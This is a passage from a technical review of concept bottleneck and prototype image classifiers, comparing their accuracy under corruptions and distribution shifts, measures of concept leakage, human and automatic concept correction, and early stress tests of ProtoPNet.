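Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, compared three concept models with such a probe, all on the same CLIP encoder. LF-CBM takes its concepts from written names, and DCBM takes them from crops of training images. PCBM uses written names for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 112 human-labelled attributes for the bird dataset. The researchers trained every model on clean images and tested it under ten corruptions. Four came from the usual benchmark, including fog and motion blur, and six imitated sensor faults such as dead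 pixels and missing lines. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with corrupted accuracy averaged over all ten types at the middle of five severity levels. The drops are clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Drop | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7 | 56.7 | 23.0 | 81.4 | 59.1 | 22.3 |
| LF-CBM | 75.5 | 53.2 | 22.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 35.4 |
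| PCBM | 72.0 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 77.7 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 35.1 | 40.7 |
| CLIP without training on the task | 68.3 | 50.7 | 17.6 | 55.4 | 41.0 | 14.4 |

The probe was the most accurate model in every condition. On ImageNet, however, LF-CBM and PCBM lost about as much accuracy as the probe when the images were corrupted. They were less accurate on corrupted images because they were already less accurate on clean ones, so the bottleneck reduced robustness little or not at all. It did reduce robustness on birds, where all three concept models lost more accuracy than the probe, by 4.6 points for PCBM, 13.1 for LF-CBM and 18.4 for DCBM.

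One likely reason for the difference is that the concept layers of LF-CBM and PCBM barely restrict the models on ImageNet. Both models compute 4,589 concept scores from an embedding of 512 numbers. Because the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, the whole model is a linear function of the embedding, like the probe. On birds, LF-CBM has 329 concepts and PCBM has 112, so the concept layer has to discard some information.

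That can't explain DCBM, which has 1,024 bird concepts and lost the most. DCBM converts its scores into proportions that add up to one. With so many concepts, each proportion is tiny and barely varies between clean images. The model then divides each proportion by its normal variation, which magnifies small disturbances. In one ImageNet photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, missing pixels reduced the leading concept's proportion from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The division turned this into a fall from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model identified the bird as an American egret.

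CLIP, in the last row of the table, is a less useful baseline. It classifies images by comparing them with the class names. It lost the least accuracy on both datasets, but on birds it started 20 points below the concept models. Because it was not trained on the task's images, its smaller drop does not isolate the effect of a concept layer.

Corruption also changed the explanations. At the highest severity, the top-ranked concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images and 89–100% of bird images, depending on the model. The embeddings changed less, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 to their clean versions (1 means the same direction). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept layer. This may be true of the explanations, but it is doubtful that it accounts for the lost accuracy, because the probe has no concept layer and still lost as much accuracy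 on ImageNet as two of the three concept models. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements do not show how much accuracy is lost at each stage.

The explanations were also less stable than the predictions. In a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten everyday classes, mild occlusion reduced DCBM's accuracy only from 94.8% to 93% but changed its top concept in 81% of images. Some of these changes may be swaps between near-equivalent concepts. Even so, a person who reads the top concept to judge a decision would often see a different reason for the same answer. A monitor that tracks only the overall size of DCBM's concept proportions could miss these changes, because that size changed by less than 0.1% even at the highest severity, so it would have to track the order of the concepts.

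Zhang and colleagues then looked for concepts that are more robust to image corruption. They measured how much each concept's score changed when they corrupted the training images, kept the most stable concepts, and retrained the final layer on clean images. Accuracy on corrupted test images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet. On birds it rose by 1.8 points for PCBM, 3.2 for LF-CBM and 9.5 for DCBM, which kept only 256 of its 1,024 concepts. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. Random selections of the same size never beat the full set, so the improvement came from which concepts were kept rather than from having fewer. In DCBM, the stable concepts tended to be large, sharp crops of whole objects, while the unstable ones tended to be thin, low-resolution slivers.

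The pruned models had an advantage over the probe because the researchers used corrupted images to choose which concepts to keep and how many. The probe still did better, scoring 59.1% on corrupted bird images compared with 52.6% for the best pruned model.

### Changed surroundings

*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on a wider range of shifts, using three kinds of concept model built on pretrained encoders. One uses a general-purpose list of concepts, one uses concepts proposed by GPT-3, and one learns its concepts by maximising accuracy, with no names chosen in advance. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes, before and after each shift.

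| Shift | Linear probe | General list | GPT-3 concepts | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 93.3 → 84.1 | 92.6 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 81.2 | 96.3 → 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 66.7 → 55.3 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 68.4 → 52.2 | 83.9 → 72.3 |
| Waterbirds, backgrounds | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 98.8 → 46.2 | 98.8 → 45.0 |
| MetaShift, surroundings | 97.3 → 80.4 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 98.0 → 83.7 | 97.2 → 90.5 |
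| Camelyon17, hospitals | 92.1 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 | 97.0 → 95.0 |

On both corruption benchmarks, the models with named concepts lost more accuracy than the probe. The model with learned concepts did better, but its concepts are the least legible of the three. That model also beat the probe by 17 points on CIFAR-100 before any corruption. A concept model with two linear layers shouldn't beat a well-trained linear probe on the same embedding by that much, so the two models probably differed in more than the bottleneck.

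When the surroundings changed, all three concept models were less accurate than the probe on Waterbirds but more accurate on MetaShift, a collection of natural photographs in which objects appear in different contexts. The model with the general concept list scored 32.0% on Waterbirds, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so it must have relied heavily on the background. Choi and colleagues note that the list contained no bird-related concepts that could have supported a robust prediction. This is an extreme case of an incomplete concept list, in which the bottleneck removed useful evidence about the bird but kept information about the background.

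The Waterbirds result is therefore strong evidence against using an unsuitable concept list, but weak evidence about bottlenecks in general. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, the concepts described only birds, and the bottleneck helped. The MetaShift result shows that concept models can beat a fair baseline even when the concepts are less carefully chosen.

### Deleting a misleading concept

If a model with readable concepts relies on the wrong ones, a person can find and delete them. An ordinary network has no list of readable concepts to edit. But deletion works only if the model has other information it can use to make predictions.

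Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested deletion with two types of final layer. In the usual linear layer, each concept contributes its score multiplied by a fixed weight. Their alternative, HCBM, learns a separate curve for each concept and adds up the values, so a concept can contribute almost nothing until its score passes a threshold. Both models used about ten concepts per class.

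One of their tests on MetaShift has five classes: airplane, bed, car, cow and keyboard. Most of the beds in the training images had cats on or near them, while the beds in the test images had dogs. The researchers deleted the "cat" concept without retraining. The linear model's accuracy on beds then fell from 78% to zero, while HCBM's fell from 87% to 82%. Over all five classes, the linear model dropped from 90.6% to 76.4% and HCBM stayed at 91.2%. The difference between the models was smaller on average over six such shifts, with the linear model dropping from 85.0% to 78.1% and HCBM from 84.8% to 83.1%.

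Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. But the test images showed dogs, and the model had recognised 78% of the beds in them before the deletion. So either the "cat" score responded to something other than cats, such as pets in general, or the deletion lowered the "bed" score so far that another class always scored higher. Neither explanation means that the model had no other evidence of a bed. The deletion clearly harmed HCBM less, but it improved HCBM's accuracy in only one of the six shifts, by 0.4 points. Both models have a concept bottleneck, and the test included no unconstrained network, so it compares final layers and doesn't show whether legible concepts improve robustness.

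On Waterbirds, deleting the background concepts without retraining also disrupted HCBM's predictions. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 97.7% on landbirds over water, but fell from 34.9% to 11.7% on waterbirds over land and from 89.3% to 36.1% on waterbirds over water, so it was now classifying most birds as landbirds. Retraining with only the bird concepts worked better, with HCBM scoring 68.1% on landbirds over water and 41.3% on waterbirds over land. The linear model improved from 61.2% to 74.5% on the first of these groups and from 22.1% to 35.2% on the second. After retraining, overall accuracy was almost equal, at 72.7% for HCBM and 71.6% for the linear model.

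### Retraining with human feedback

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) identifies two reasons why deleting concepts can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the deleted information (a form of leakage), and the model may never have learned to use the right concepts because the shortcut was enough. The paper's method, CBDebug, therefore also changes the training data.

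In CBDebug, a person first marks the concepts that should not affect the decision, such as "beach" or "forest" for a bird classifier. The scores of these concepts give a rough measure of how much of the misleading cue each training image contains. CBDebug then shuffles the labels among the images, which breaks the link between label and cue, and trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of labels and cue scores from real ones. Each image receives the weight η/(1 − η), where η is the small classifier's probability that the image's label and cue scores come from the shuffled data.

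Combinations that are rare in the real data therefore receive larger weights. On Waterbirds, waterbirds over land received an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds over water 0.6. With perfect knowledge of the backgrounds, the first weight would be about 15, because the training set has 56 images of waterbirds over land and would have about 825 if backgrounds and labels were independent. The concept scores recover only part of the information in real background labels.

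CBDebug also edits some of the low-weight images. It might add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird over water, so that land plants no longer indicate a landbird. The model then retrains on the weighted and edited images.

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts in PIP-Net, a prototype network, and in PCBM with text concepts. In this version of MetaShift, the models distinguish cats from dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the combination of class and surroundings where it does worst.

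| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | PCBM, Waterbirds | PCBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Delete concepts | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Delete, then retrain normally | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion helped PIP-Net a little and harmed PCBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts and PCBM only 10 to 30, leaving PCBM with fewer alternatives. Normal retraining often brought the shortcut back through different concepts. In one example on Waterbirds, PCBM's top five concepts for waterbirds included "sea", "harbor" and "lake" before normal retraining, and "beach" and "water" afterward. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". CBDebug gave the best result of the four methods in every column, but the size of its gain for PCBM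 on Waterbirds is uncertain because the standard deviation across sessions was 16.2 points. Reweighting without image editing did slightly better than CBDebug there, at 55.6%.

The fairest test of the human contribution compares CBDebug with methods that try to find the exceptional images automatically. Enouen and Galhotra applied two of these methods to PIP-Net. The better one reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug beat it by 4.0 and 1.3 points, but both margins are smaller than the standard deviation of CBDebug's results.

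The experiments don't include an ordinary network with the same encoder. For Waterbirds, a rough comparison is the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from an ordinary network trained with true background labels. The encoders differ, so we can't use these numbers to rank the methods precisely. But 79.4% is no reason to think that a repaired concept model is more robust than an ordinary network trained to handle the same shift. CBDebug's advantage is practical, since it requires someone to judge a list of concepts rather than label the background of every training image.

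The task was also easier than it would be after deployment. The instructions explained what a spurious concept was and gave an example, and the researchers had added some likely spurious concepts to the text concepts. Even then, two people reviewing the same PCBM agreed on only 51.4% of the concepts on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. Agreement on PIP-Net's image patches was much higher, at 97.9% and 82.4%.

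The method requires concepts whose relevance a person or another model can judge. When GPT-3.5 marked the text concepts, PCBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 58.3%, compared with 51.9% when the students marked them. On CelebA, where the models distinguish blonde from dark hair and gender is the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

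### Adapting to unlabelled images

Choi and colleagues repaired their concept models with CONDA, a method that uses unlabelled images from the new distribution and needs no human feedback on which concepts are wrong. For each image, CONDA takes a provisional label from the linear probe or from CLIP without task training, whichever is more confident. It then adjusts the concepts so that their scores for each class resemble those in training, adjusts the final layer to fit the provisional labels, and adds a few new concepts.

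On Waterbirds, adaptation raised the accuracy of the general-list model from 32.0% to 60.7%, and that of the other two models from about 45% to between 61% and 63%. On MetaShift, all three reached almost 94%. CLIP without task training scored similarly on the same images, at 61.1% and 94.7%. Where a concept model had been more accurate than the classifiers that supplied its labels, adaptation made it worse. For example, the model with learned concepts fell from 89.8% to 85.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 95.0% to 92.5% on images from new hospitals.

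This pattern suggests that the concept models mostly learned to imitate the black-box classifiers. Comparing an adapted concept model with an unadapted probe is unfair, because only the concept model has learned from images in the new distribution.

Only some of the adapted concepts were more sensible. An automatic labelling method matched three of the five new concepts in the Waterbirds model to feathers, wings and beak, which the original list lacked. But land-related concepts, which had counted towards "landbird", now counted towards "waterbird". The model had partly replaced the training set's shortcut with the opposite one, which would fail if waterbirds appeared against water backgrounds again.

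## Tests of whether named concepts mean what their names say

Deleting or correcting a concept works as intended only if the concept's score measures what its name says. After Bénard and colleagues deleted "cat", their linear model no longer recognised beds with dogs on them, which left it unclear what the "cat" score measured. A score may respond to the wrong thing, as when "webbed feet" responds to water, or leak extra information about the label, and either fault can leave accuracy on familiar data unchanged.

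### How a concept score leaks

Suppose a bottleneck model has one concept, "hooked beak", and has to tell apart two equally common species that both have hooked beaks. Knowing the true concept would give only 50% accuracy. But the model outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If g gives species A a score of 0.95 and species B a score of 0.75, f can separate them perfectly with a cut-off at 0.85. Concept accuracy is also 100%, because both scores are above 0.5, the usual threshold for "present".

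Joint training encourages a model to give two species different scores for a concept they share, because the difference helps it tell them apart. If both species score 0.95, the average concept penalty (the negative logarithm of the score) is 0.05. Lowering species B's score to 0.75 raises the average to 0.17, but the label penalty can then fall from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to almost zero. The change reduces the total penalty whenever λ, the weight on concept accuracy, is below about 5.9.

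If someone corrects "hooked beak" to exactly 1, f classifies every bird as species A, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The model can also fail after a distribution shift. If g lowers the score over water because species B usually appears there, it will also give a bird of species A over water a score of 0.75. The model will misclassify that bird while correctly reporting a hooked beak, so an overseer who checks the concepts will find nothing wrong.

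In sequential training, the label penalty doesn't affect g. Its concept scores may still differ between species, for instance because one species' beak is harder to see, and f can learn to use the difference. Independent training avoids this because f learns only from true concept values. Another remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before f uses it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that rounding reduces leakage without eliminating it. With many concepts, a pattern of wrong concept values can also identify a class.

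Researchers found the problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced bottleneck models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts that Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps in 2021 to see which parts of an image influenced each concept. They found that a model could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores can carry information about other concepts or the label, which f can then use. Saliency maps show where a model is sensitive, but measuring how much label information a score contains requires a different kind of test.

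### Measuring leakage

The most direct measure is how much the predicted concepts ĉ reveal about the label y beyond what the true concepts c reveal. Makonnen and colleagues write it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. In the hooked-beak example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the predicted score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. To estimate leakage on real data, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare their prediction losses. On synthetic data where the leakage was known, the estimates generally rose and fell with it. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, so small differences between models may be estimation noise.

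*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) separately scores the information a concept carries about the label and the information it carries about other concepts. The second kind matters for intervention because correcting "wing colour" may also change information about the beak that the model has stored in that concept.

Another approach is to predict the label from concepts that should be irrelevant to it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the true concepts by their correlation with the label, weakest first. They train one linear classifier on the weakest true concept and another on the model's prediction of that concept, then repeat this with the two weakest, the three weakest and so on. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts performs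 better, those predictions contain label information that the true concepts lack. The score averages the gaps in performance between the two classifiers, counting negative gaps as zero, and has a maximum of 1.

A cruder control removes the concepts' meaning by shuffling the concept labels among training images or using random concepts. If label accuracy doesn't fall, it can't depend on what the concepts mean. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested random concepts, each a random combination of a pretrained network's internal features. As they added more random concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models of the same size with random concepts.

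High label accuracy is very weak evidence that a large concept layer is meaningful. If the network's features vary in only m independent directions, m random combinations of those features are generally enough to reconstruct them, and the final layer can then work like an ordinary classifier. The ImageNet models that Zhang and colleagues tested had more than enough concept scores for this.

### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

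*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but allows it to encode other information too. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

To test this, they left some of each dataset's known factors out of the concept list, then measured how much a model's concept units reduced uncertainty about those factors beyond what the true concepts revealed. They also trained a strict version, MCBM, with a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed value for "present" or "absent", so that the unit's score depends as little as possible on anything else. The table gives percentages, and the "strict" columns show MCBM at its strictest setting.

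| Dataset | Withheld information, ordinary network | Withheld information, bottleneck | Withheld information, strict | Label accuracy, bottleneck | Label accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

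The first row is the clearest evidence. The listed concepts support only about 25% accuracy on MPI3D, yet the bottleneck model reached 99.9%, so most of its correct answers depended on information that the concepts do not contain. On birds and animals, much less information could leak, and removing part of it lowered accuracy by two to four points. The "never" in the paper's title is too strong, because these bottlenecks were jointly trained. In Koh and colleagues' independent models, f is not trained on soft scores.

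The missing constraint also makes interventions less reliable. Some bottleneck models pass on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no finite score corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected unit to the 95th percentile of its usual scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". If the unit also carries other information, it has no single correct value, and the correction replaces that information with an arbitrary value. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's error. Interventions worked best in MCBM with a low or medium penalty.

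### Concept labels from other models

Debole and colleagues compared a bottleneck trained on expert labels with several that get their concept labels from a vision-language model, all using the same concept list. The automatic labels varied greatly in quality. On birds, 97% of the attributes that the detector Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of those present. On simple computer-rendered shapes, no more than 32% of the attributes that any labelling model marked as present were correct. The researchers suspect that the rendered images were too unlike the labelling models' training data. If so, a distribution shift can corrupt the concepts before the bottleneck is trained.

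On CelebA, the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. All the models did this well, with F1 scores of at least 0.95. The expert-labelled model had a leakage score of 0.41, and the automatically labelled ones ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. A score of 0.99 means that attributes that should reveal little about gender carried nearly the maximum measurable information about it.

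A model can have low leakage and still have poor concepts. On birds, LF-CBM had a leakage score of 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the expert-labelled model, and their label scores were nearly equal (0.68 and 0.69). But LF-CBM's concept score was only 0.25, compared with 0.91. (Guessing should give 0.5 on this scale, so the concept scores are safer to use as a ranking than as absolute values.) The leakage measure counts only what the predicted concepts reveal about the species beyond what the true concepts reveal. Here the true concepts already identify the species, so there is almost nothing more to reveal.

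Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a stricter test on synthetic images of single objects, where an object's shape, colour and texture together determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. They trained concept layers from different sources and gave each one a trained final layer. They then replaced the final layer with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

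| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Class, trained final layer | Class, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors, task images | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP, task images | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3, task images | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO, task images | 85 | 100 | 4 |

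The failures could not be seen with the trained final layer, because it had learned to decode whatever the concept layer produced. They all showed up when the correct rule was used instead, though this is a strict test because one wrong concept can change the class. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule did little better than guessing (2.8%). Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts. A model that rarely marks any concept as present can still have high concept accuracy, because most concepts are absent from any one image.

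Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out in training. The vision-language models made systematic errors, so the concept layer learned them. The second row is the most relevant to deployment, since the concept definitions stayed the same and only the images changed. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart could predict such failures without concept labels for the new images. Across pairs of four image sets, how well the classifier did this correlated above 0.9 with the error of the transferred concepts. Developers could run this check before deployment, although the evidence comes from one synthetic task.

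### Changing one attribute at a time

A model can get the attributes right in ordinary bird photographs by recognising the species and reproducing its usual list. Koh and colleagues' training labels allow this kind of reasoning shortcut because they give every bird of a species the same list. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for it with pictures of familiar species that have one attribute unusual for that species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

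Image generators prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tend to draw a normal blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions were similar, then gradually let the images diverge and discarded the second. They made 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute and kept the 50 in which another model detected the new attribute with the most confidence. People then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and pairings. The final benchmark has 38,400 images of 33 species with 32 substituted attributes.

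The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns show how often a model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly marked the old one as absent. CEM, a concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score.

| Model | New attribute present | Old attribute absent | All attributes, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
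| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Independent, labels for each image | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Joint, labels for each image | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that no concept model reached the 50% expected from chance on the new attribute. That comparison is too harsh, because a model that usually predicts "absent" will score low in the first column and high in the second. A model that ignores the image is a better baseline, and its two scores should add up to about 100. CEM's scores add up to 133, so it detects some changes. The two standard bottlenecks total 92 and 88, which is worse than ignoring the image, because they often predict the attribute that the species normally has. They are also the two most accurate on ordinary photographs.

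Labelling each image separately did not solve the problem, and large pretrained models had it too. When choosing among the options for each attribute, the best of these models, EVA-CLIP, picked the new option 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for chance. Some of the drop could come from the generated images rather than the changed attribute, although people found the images easy to read. The results are strong evidence that 97% concept accuracy on familiar species does not show that a model recognises the attributes.

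### Correcting concepts after a shift

If predicted concepts are unreliable on unfamiliar images, a person can still supply the right ones. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a hard bottleneck in which correcting one concept also updates related ones, so confirming a black crown raises the predicted probability of a black throat. On familiar photographs of birds, five corrections raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, while an ordinary hard bottleneck rose from 67.3% to 76.8%.

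These figures overstate what an expert could do with a real photograph. The "true" concepts in the bird dataset come from a list of attributes for each species, so each correction gives the model a clue about the species. Bader and colleagues checked 17 attributes and found that human annotators had marked an attribute as present in only 57.5% of the images for which the species' list includes it. Links between concepts may also mislead the model after a distribution shift. If a bird has an unfamiliar combination of crown and throat, correcting one could wrongly change the model's prediction for the other.

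In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied interventions on shifted inputs. They added speckled noise to at most 10% of the values in test images, then corrected randomly chosen concepts. As they corrected more concepts, a plain bottleneck model's accuracy on noisy images converged to its accuracy on clean ones. The architecture makes this almost inevitable, because each correction replaces a score with a constant. Once every concept has been corrected, f receives the same input whether the image was clean or noisy.

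Models with side channels did not recover in this way. In a CEM, each concept has one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and the model mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. A correction selects one of the two lists. But the model computes both lists from the image, so they also carry label information that the named concepts lack. Noise distorts that information, and the distortion remains after a person has corrected every concept, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

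Side channels help a model stay accurate when its concept list is incomplete. With only a random quarter of the bird concepts, the plain bottleneck's accuracy on clean images fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while CEM's fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%. With a tenth of the animal concepts, the plain model fell from 87.5% to 76.3% and CEM from 91.1% to 90.1%. Designers with an incomplete list must therefore choose between letting information bypass the concepts, which keeps the model accurate on familiar inputs, and blocking the bypass so that the model remains correctable on unfamiliar ones.

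Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for correctability. After a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those corrected concepts. If the model is less accurate than that, ignoring the image and predicting from the corrected concepts alone would give better results.

### MixCEM's gate

Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use the side channel only when the input looks familiar. It represents each concept as

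global part + (1 − H(p)) × image-specific part

The global part is the same for every image, and the image-specific part carries the leaked information. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability p. If the model is 99% sure that a concept is present, H is 0.08 and the gate lets through 92% of the image-specific part. If the model is 80% sure, the gate lets through 28%, and at 50% it lets through nothing. The gate relies on the observation that concept predictions were less certain on noisy images.

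The researchers also train the model to work without the side channel. They add a penalty for predicting the wrong label from the true concepts and global parts alone, and they randomly remove image-specific parts during training. After training, they recalibrate the concept probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty.

With the reduced bird list, MixCEM was as accurate as CEM on clean images (74.5%). After interventions on noisy images, it was more accurate than the other models with side channels, by up to about 48% over CEM on the reduced animal list. It usually met the minimum standard, but fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA. Without interventions, its advantage was smaller. With noise in 5% of the pixels on the reduced bird task, MixCEM scored 29.7% and CEM 24.1%, so both lost most of their accuracy.

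The gate is less suited to spurious correlations, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a familiar background appears behind the wrong bird. MixCEM still did better than the other side-channel models on TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues' dataset with shuffled backgrounds. It beat IntCEM, a version of CEM trained for interventions, by more than ten points when the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected. The global parts probably contributed more to MixCEM's performance than the gate did. ProbCBM, which also uses global representations, was more accurate than MixCEM on the shuffled images when the concept list was complete and there were no interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM doesn't always recover its full accuracy after corrections, and that nobody can correct a concept that the shift has made unrecognisable.

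### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led that study, has since argued that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be less accurate than it could be, and few people will use it. He calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation preserves the label information missing from the concepts, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that an intervention changes.

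To encourage this, training penalizes wrong label predictions made after all the true concepts have been inserted. In a test on birds with 22 of the 112 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, but the one with unnamed units responded better to interventions.

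The model also appeared to use the named concepts normally. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in this model and in an independent bottleneck, and found that 4.3 matched on average. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while the leaky model without the new penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent bottleneck. This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins interventions or replaces the named concepts.

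However, the experiments do not test distribution shift. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts and make interventions less effective after a shift, but sets these concerns aside because shortcuts affect all deep networks. That is a weak reason when a developer has chosen a bottleneck to restrict what the network can use. The leaky model's advantage of almost 26 points comes through unnamed units. That advantage may survive a change of background if those units encode the shape of the bird's head, but not if they encode the background. Developers could get some indication of which they encode by replacing the units with constants and measuring how much accuracy the model loses before and after a shift.

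## Stress tests of prototype networks and concept layers

Unlike named concepts, prototypes have no human-supplied labels that researchers can check them against. Researchers have tested prototype networks mainly by searching for inputs that make the displayed matches misleading, and they have attacked concept layers in the same way.

### One classification, step by step

ProtoPNet calculates the distance between each of a photograph's 49 patches and each of the model's 2,000 bird prototypes, for a total of 98,000 distances. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the model then enlarges each prototype's map of scores and lays it over the photograph as a heat map, so that a person can see where the match is.

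A much smaller hypothetical network shows how the scores lead to a decision. It distinguishes two species, with two prototypes each, and describes each patch with two numbers instead of the usual 128 or more. In the new photograph, the head patch is (0.7, 0.2) and the wing patch is (0.3, 0.7). The scores in the table use ProtoPNet's formula, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), with ε = 0.0001.

| Prototype | Stored numbers | Closest patch | d² | Score |
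|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | (0.8, 0.3) | Head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Species A, wing | (0.2, 0.9) | Wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Species B, head | (0.4, 0.3) | Head | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Species B, wing | (0.6, 0.9) | Wing | 0.13 | 2.16 |

If the final layer simply adds up each species' scores, A gets 6.97 and B gets 4.56. Applying a softmax to these totals gives A a probability of 92%.

Suppose the first number depends partly on the shape of the head and partly on how the image file was compressed. Saving the photograph in another format moves the head patch to (0.5, 0.2), although the picture looks the same to a person. The two head scores swap, so A now totals 5.44 and B totals 6.09. The network therefore classifies the bird as B and displays its head beside species B's stored head.

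A prototype network can learn any feature that separates the species in its training set, including features people can't see or would ignore. Its heat map can also mislead, because a patch's numbers also depend on pixels outside the highlighted square.

Even on ordinary photographs, a single prototype often represents several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) compares prototype networks on purity, which is how consistently the image patches closest to a prototype show the same part of a bird. ProtoPNet scored 0.44 out of 1. ProtoPool, the most accurate network in the comparison, scored only 0.35, so a network can classify birds well with prototypes that mix several parts. Newer designs score much higher. In one of them, a prototype responded to both heads and wings, and splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

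### Small perturbations and image compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested each direction of this equivalence separately.

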